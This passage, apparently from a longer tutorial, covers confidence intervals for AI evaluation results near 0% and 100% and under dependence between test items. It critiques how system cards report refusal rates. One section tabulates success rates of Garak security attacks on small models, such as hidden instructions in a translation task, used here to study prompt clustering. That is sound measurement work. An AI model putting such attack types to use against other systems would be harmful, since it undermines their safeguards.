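The columns differ because the correlation doesn't determine the group sizes. For rare failures, the design effect is about $E[B^2]/E[B]$, which is at least the average size $E[B]$. The effective sample size therefore gives a limit that is too high when group sizes vary. For a claim about harmful behaviour, a limit that is too high is safer than one that is too low, provided that the correlation itself is not too low.

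Bowyer and colleagues' full method averages over a prior distribution for the correlation instead of fixing its value. With their priors, the limit is a little over 3%. A prior concentrated near zero correlation would give a limit near 0.3%, and a run with no failures would do little to correct that prior.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The normal interval uses the variance at the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead uses the variance at each candidate rate $\theta$, and contains every $\theta$ for which

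$$|\hat p-\theta|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

After zero failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to $3.84/(n+3.84)$. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate failure rate if that rate would produce at least as many failures as observed, or at most as many, less than 2.5% of the time. The simple Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of the resulting beta distribution.

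| Method | 0 failures in 1,000 | 1 failure | 3 failures | Coverage at a true rate of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% exactly | −0.10% to 0.30% | −0.04% to 0.64% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 97% |
| Exact | 0% to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.06% to 0.87% | 99% |
| Bayesian | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.11% to 0.87% | 97% |

The upper limits after zero failures are above 0.30% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side. The Bayesian interval always excludes a rate of exactly zero.

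For a safety limit on independent items, the exact interval is a better choice than the Wilson or Bayesian interval, because only the exact interval guarantees 95% coverage at every true failure rate. At a rate of 0.017%, the Wilson interval has 84% coverage, because a single failure puts its lower end above the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary.

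None of these intervals accounts for dependence. Suppose a model fails all 20 items from one of the 50 templates and passes the other 980. Treating the items as independent, the exact interval for the failure rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimated design effect is 20, so the data are equivalent to one failure in 50 independent items, and the exact interval becomes 0.05% to 10.6%. The Wilson interval is similar, at 0.4% to 10.5%. The clustered normal interval is −1.9% to 5.9%, and its upper end is much too low.

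Survey statisticians have used such adjustments for decades. In 1998, *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* proposed one for the exact interval that reduces the effective sample size further when there are few clusters. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call the corresponding adjustment of the Wilson interval ad hoc. The theory in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* assumes that the true proportion stays away from 0 and 1 as the effective sample grows. The number of failures then grows without limit, so the theory doesn't cover a test with three expected failures.

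For scores that are not simply pass or fail, *Scoring What Matters* considers empirical Bernstein intervals, which add a term based on the range of possible scores. If 1,000 independent scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are all zero, the standard version gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.86%, nearly three times the exact limit for pass/fail items.

### How recent evaluations report extreme rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports many rates near 0% and 100%. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, and the table gives no margin of error for that rate. The earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% (± 0.01%). On harmful requests about child safety, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.90% (± 0.15%) of the time, so the range extends past 100%.

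Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has the same pattern. It describes the single-turn child-safety tests as saturated at 100%, gives no margin for them, and reports a refusal rate of 0.01% (± 0.02%) on questions about eating disorders. The normal formula produces symmetric margins that can extend past the ends of the scale and that shrink to zero at 0% and 100%, which makes the most extreme results look the most certain.

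The items probably depend on each other as well. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that its benign prompts were translated into several languages. Suppose a test has 4,000 original prompts in seven languages, or 28,000 items. After zero refusals, the upper limit is 0.011% if the items are independent and 0.075% if each prompt succeeds or fails in all seven languages together. A system with a true refusal rate of 0.01% would refuse nothing 6% of the time in the first case and 67% of the time in the second. In the second case, a result of 0% would be weak evidence of an improvement on 0.01%.

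The conversation tests are much smaller. Anthropic's new test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. With no failures in the 160 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.9% if conversations were independent and 17% if the ten conversations in each scenario always passed or failed together.

Several other 2026 evaluations use Wilson intervals. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests whether models format Markdown text correctly, uses them because the normal interval for 180 failures in 180 prompts has zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports an upper limit of 5.6% for the failure rate after no failures in 65 responses.

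*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) measures how often models claim protective abilities they don't have. It computes each Wilson interval from 100 independent sessions, so a count of zero gives an upper limit of 3.7%. This interval is reasonable for the rate in one scenario, where only the model's answers vary. A claim about service conversations in general would be based on the study's six service scenarios, however many sessions each had.

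Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes a more extreme case. A test set for a medical urgency classifier had 17,942 rows, all derived from nine sentences. If a classifier made no errors, the upper confidence limit on its error rate would be 0.017% if rows were independent and 28% if all variants of a sentence passed or failed together. The correct limit would probably be between the two, because variants of a sentence don't always get the same result. One of Bayizere's models changed its predicted urgency for 31.5% of inputs when only the capitalisation changed. Bayizere's acceptance test counts distinct sentences instead of rows, and it gave no verdict on this set.

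## What if nobody knows which items depend on each other?

In most of the examples so far, the evaluator knew which items shared a template, a passage or a grader, but many benchmarks don't record this. One question scraped from a website may be a reworded copy of another, and two programming tasks may rely on the same obscure library without anyone noticing. The evaluator then has to look for the missing edges of the dependency graph and work out how much any that remain undiscovered could distort the confidence interval.

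### Why one run is not enough

A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, but a single run gives only 1,000 scores. Suppose a system fails all ten questions about tides. Its scores would be the same whether it misunderstood something the questions share or the evaluator happened to draw ten hard questions independently.

A single run can test a grouping that someone proposed in advance, because scores that agree more within groups than between them are evidence of clusters. But it can't reveal the grouping, because putting all the passes in one group and all the failures in another produces perfect agreement within groups even if the items are independent.

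Rerunning the system on the same questions shows only whether answers fail together by chance, for instance because a tool was briefly unavailable. It can't reveal dependence from shared passages or templates, because those stay the same in every run.

The best evidence of dependence is a record of each item's template, source document, author or seed question. Without records, the evaluator can search for near-duplicates. A program lists pairs of items that share long runs of words or have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts, with similar lists for similar meanings), and a person reads the pairs. If it is unclear whether two items depend on each other, it is safer to draw an edge between them.

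### What other models' scores reveal

Scores from many models give several observations for each pair of items. Almost any two items correlate across models, because strong models tend to pass both and weak models tend to fail both. Test theory removes this effect before looking for dependence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses a standard model in which a system of ability $\eta$ passes item $i$ with probability

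$$p_i(\eta)=c_i+\frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\eta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones, and $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak system passes anyway. The residual is a system's score on an item minus the probability of passing given by the formula. Yen's $Q_3$, a statistic from 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across systems.

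With 100 independent models, about 2% of unrelated item pairs would have a $Q_3$ above 0.20 by chance, more than the 1% that the study found on HellaSwag. With 3,000, practically none would. The study used more than 3,000 models, but public leaderboards contain many closely related models, so the effective number of independent models is smaller.

The average $Q_3$ is harder to interpret. On HellaSwag it was only 0.004, but if that were the average correlation between the study's 5,600 items over repeated evaluations, the design effect would be 23 and the i.i.d. interval almost five times too narrow. However, errors in the estimated abilities can produce a small positive $Q_3$ even when no items depend on each other. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which examines pairs of yes/no grading criteria, addresses this by estimating the quality of each answer without the two criteria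 under test, then running the same analysis on simulated data in which the criteria are independent. Only a correlation above the simulated level is evidence of dependence.

Even a perfectly measured $Q_3$ differs from the correlation that determines one model's standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with ten variants each, and a model passes variants of the easy half with probability 0.9 and variants of the hard half with probability 0.5. If models differ only in overall ability, every $Q_3$ is zero, because the calculation removes each item's difficulty. But another evaluation would draw different templates, and variants of the same template share its difficulty, so their intraclass correlation is 0.19. The i.i.d. interval then has only about 77% coverage.

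$Q_3$ can also be positive when one model's scores are independent. Some models know more history than their overall ability suggests, so pairs of history questions have a positive $Q_3$. But if every version of the benchmark contains the same number of independently drawn history questions, one model's scores on them are still independent. $Q_3$ can therefore help find pairs of items that may depend on each other, but it can't supply the intraclass correlation. To estimate that, the evaluator needs a proposed grouping and scores that still include the differences in difficulty, as in Qiu's analysis of earlier systems on SWE-bench.

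### Can the text of the prompts show the clusters?

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer clusters from embeddings. They first measured how strongly prompts cluster in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, using the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for points scattered uniformly at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. These values are weak evidence that scores are dependent, because the calculation uses no scores and even unrelated questions on a few subjects would not be spread uniformly.

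Their Bayesian model treats the number of clusters $G$ as unknown. For $n$ prompts with $K$ attempts each, it assumes

$$G=\min(n,B+1),\quad B\sim\text{Binomial}(50n,\,0.01),\qquad x_i\sim\text{Binomial}(K,p_c),\quad p_c\sim\text{Beta}(1,1),$$

where $x_i$ is the number of successes on prompt $i$ and $p_c$ is the success rate of its cluster $c$. For each value of $G$, an algorithm merges the most similar prompts until $G$ clusters remain. The method draws many values of $G$ and weights each by how well its clusters explain the observed successes. The final score is the plain average of $p_c$ over clusters, so a cluster of 20 prompts counts no more than a single unusual prompt.

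Llewellyn and colleagues describe the prior for $G$ as relatively diffuse, but for 1,000 prompts it puts 95% of its probability between about 457 and 545 clusters. Their results changed little under other diffuse priors, but the benchmarks they tested had only 36 to 64 prompts.

These benchmarks come from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, responded to every prompt 25 times. The table gives the success rates of attacks on Mamba. The last column shows how much clustering reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts.

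| Attack | Prompts | Ordinary estimate and 95% interval | Estimate and interval with inferred clusters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting terminal control codes | 58 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) | 73% |
| Asking for endless repetition | 36 | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60) | 37% |
| Hiding instructions in a translation task | 64 | 0.41 (0.36 to 0.46) | 0.43 (0.39 to 0.46) | 5% |
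| Eliciting non-existent JavaScript packages | 64 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.05) | 25% |

Items with similar text need not have dependent scores. "What is 17 + 24?" and "What is 17 × 24?" differ by one character but test different skills, while two translations of the same problem may have no words in common. For Garak, the better predictions show that similar prompts did have similar success rates, but the size of the gain varied greatly, and many Garak prompts are variations on known attacks. For MMLU and GSM8K, the study measured only how similar the text was.

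An evaluator can test the assumption by checking whether more similar pairs of items have larger residual correlations. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) uses a rank correlation for this kind of check on conventional tests. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports residual dependence separately for pairs with low and high text similarity.

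The table's intervals with inferred clusters are a bigger problem. They were narrower than the ordinary ones for both models on all four attacks, although positive dependence between prompts of the same kind should widen an interval. They are narrower because the method averages over the clusters in the benchmark and includes no variance from having drawn those clusters instead of others. The intervals may suit a claim about these clusters, but they are too narrow for a claim about new attacks. For that claim, the evaluator could keep the inferred clusters and compute a clustered standard error.

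### How much omitted correlation would change the conclusion?

Even a careful search can miss edges. The table shows how a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of items affects an i.i.d. interval.

| Items | Design effect | How much wider the interval should be | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.22 times | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.41 times | 83% |
| 5,000 | 6.0 | 2.45 times | 58% |
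| 10,000 | 11.0 | 3.32 times | 45% |

For items with equal variance, the error in the reported standard error depends on each item's total correlation with the items that the graph fails to join to it. Let $h$ be the average of this total over all items. In the table, $h$ is about 0.5 for 500 items and 5 for 5,000. Ten missing neighbours per item, each with a correlation of 0.05, would also give 0.5. If the reported standard error already accounts for a design effect of $d$, the true design effect is $d+h$, so the standard error should be $\sqrt{1+h/d}$ times the reported value.

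This leads to a simple sensitivity check. Suppose that a reported difference is $z$ standard errors from zero. It stops being significant at the 5% level when

$$h\ge d\left[\left(\frac{z}{1.96}\right)^2-1\right].$$

The formula doesn't include the number of items. In the earlier example, two models score 72% and 70% on 5,000 items, with a paired standard error of 0.64 points. Here $z=3.1$ and $d=1$, so an $h$ of about 1.5 would overturn the result. A correlation of 0.1 between the models' score differences within groups of 17 items would be enough to do this, as would a correlation of 0.0003 between the differences for all pairs of items. With the same standard error, overturning a five-point lead would take an $h$ of almost 15.

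Whether an $h$ of 1.5 is plausible depends on the benchmark and the target. In the MMLU-Pro comparisons described earlier, treating subjects as random clusters corresponds to an $h$ of about 0.9 for a typical pair of neighbouring models, but about 30 for one pair. So a two-point lead on such a test is fragile if the claim extends to other subjects.

An evaluator who doesn't know every edge can still compute a worst case from an upper limit on how many neighbours each item has. The design effect never exceeds $D+1$, so if no item has more than nine neighbours, multiplying the i.i.d. standard error by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ is enough. *Confidence intervals for means under constrained dependence* (2016) develops conservative variance estimates for partly known graphs, including those where only this upper limit is known.

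Missing edges also make the bounds on the normal approximation's error look smaller than they are. If the largest degree is really 19 instead of 9, the term with $(D+1)^2$ in Janisch and Lehéricy's bound is four times as large. The sensitivity check corrects only the standard error, so it doesn't address this problem. As the consistency test showed, an average can be far from normal even when no two items are correlated.

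### Dependence that fades instead of stopping

Sometimes no graph with few edges is correct, because every item depends slightly on many others. For example, when items ask about passages from one long document, consecutive passages have the most in common, but even distant ones are slightly related, so a dependency graph would have to join every pair of items.

Ignoring the weakest dependencies may do little harm. In the earlier chain of 400 items, neighbours had a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation continues as 0.09, 0.027 and so on for items further apart, the design effect is 1.86 instead of 1.6, so a standard error that includes only the correlation between neighbours is about 7% too small. Two kinds of theorem can be used to prove a central limit theorem in such cases.

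Féray's *Weighted dependency graphs* gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. For scores in a fixed range, the main condition is that every group $B$ of $r$ items satisfies

$$\bigl|\kappa(X_i;\ i\in B)\bigr|\le C_r\,M(B),$$

where the constant $C_r$ doesn't change as the benchmark grows. The joint cumulant $\kappa$ is the covariance for two items and the expected product of the three deviations from the mean for three items. $M(B)$ is the largest product of weights over any $r-1$ edges that connect the whole group. For three items, it is the product of the two largest weights.

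The sum of an item's weights then replaces its degree. Roughly, the total score approaches a normal distribution if the largest such sum becomes small relative to the standard deviation of the total. This solves the earlier problem of drawing questions without replacement from a finite bank. The ordinary dependency graph is complete in that case, but each weight is about one divided by the size of the bank, so an item's weights add up to at most about 1. Féray proves a closely related result for random graphs with a fixed number of edges.

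Small correlations between pairs don't show that the condition holds, because the condition applies to groups of every size. In the consistency test, all covariances are zero, but the three agreements among the same three answers have a joint cumulant of 1/8, so their weights can't all be small. Féray's examples, such as random permutations and Markov chains, have formulas for their joint moments. *Weighted dependency graphs and the Ising model* (2016) applies the theory to a standard model of magnetism. Nobody has formulas for the joint moments of a collection of benchmark questions.

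*Limit Theorems for Network Dependent Random Variables* (Kojevnikov, Marmer and Song, 2019) instead assumes that dependence fades with distance in a known network, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two items. For any two groups of items at least $s$ links apart, the covariance between bounded, smooth functions of their scores must stay below a multiple of $\theta_s$, and $\theta_s$ must shrink quickly enough as $s$ grows.

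How quickly $\theta_s$ must fall with distance depends on the network. A chain has only two items at each distance from a given item, but in a random network the number can multiply with every step. If scores lie in a fixed range and items have at most five links on average, one of their sufficient conditions requires $\theta_s$ to fall by a factor of more than 125 with each step.

Like the neighbourhood estimator, their variance estimator adds up products of deviations and can be negative, but it gives less weight to more distant pairs of items and none to pairs beyond a cutoff. For the 400-item chain, their recommended cutoff is about 17 steps.

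This approach is also less sensitive to missing links. A missing link usually only makes two items look further apart than they are, which reduces the weight on their product. Kojevnikov and colleagues prove that the estimate still approaches the true variance as long as few dependent pairs appear completely unconnected.

Some benchmarks have a usable measure of distance between items. Questions about a book have an order, and programming tasks can be linked through the files they change. A collection of unrelated exam questions has no natural distance. The evaluator can always compute the similarity between the questions' embeddings, but would still need evidence that dependence fades as similarity falls. High dimensions make this requirement stricter. For scores on a regular grid with $d$ dimensions, Liu and Austern require dependence to fall faster than $\ell^{-2d}$ at distance $\ell$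 to obtain the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate in Wasserstein distance. That means faster than $\ell^{-2}$ on a line but faster than $\ell^{-20}$ in ten dimensions, and embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions.

### One leaderboard under two graphs

When the graph is uncertain, an evaluator can report results under more than one graph. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by average score on six benchmarks. They first treated all items as independent and found that only three of 394 leads between adjacent models from different providers were significant in a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.645 standard errors. They then treated the 57 subjects of MMLU, one of the six benchmarks, as random clusters.

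With subjects as clusters, the standard error for the top model's lead rose only from 0.402 to 0.414 percentage points, and the lead fell from 2.61 to 2.53 standard errors. The second-ranked model's lead fell from 3.26 to 3.18 standard errors, and both leads remained significant. The third-ranked model's lead had been 1.81 standard errors, so a 21% increase in variance was enough to make it lose significance. Of the three results, only the third depends on how MMLU's questions are grouped.

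Leads changed so little because much of the variation between subjects cancels in a paired comparison, though not in a single model's score. In a separate experiment, Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and averaged their scores on MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU contributed 9% of the variance of this average when items were treated as independent and 87% when subjects were treated as random. These shares imply that clustering multiplied the variance of the MMLU score by about 65.

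The choice of graph also affected the main question of the audit, which was how much a company can inflate its lead by privately testing many variants of a model and submitting only the best. The inflation is smaller if the variants' scores rise and fall together when the benchmark changes. For the five Qwen variants, the median correlation between two variants' scores was 0.46 with independent items and 0.92 with random subjects.

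The number and similarity of a company's hidden variants are usually unknown, so Yang and Chen calculate how similar the variants would have to be for a lead to remain significant. Their reference case is 27 variants, the number Meta reportedly tested on another platform before releasing Llama 4. In their basic calculation, the top model's lead remains significant if the scores of every pair of variants have a correlation of at least 0.69 with independent items, or 0.86 with random subjects. Allowing for uncertainty in the other estimated quantities raises the 0.69 to 0.85. In 12 families of related public models, the least similar pair in each family had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.79 with independent items, so the top model's lead might not remain significant after this much hidden testing.
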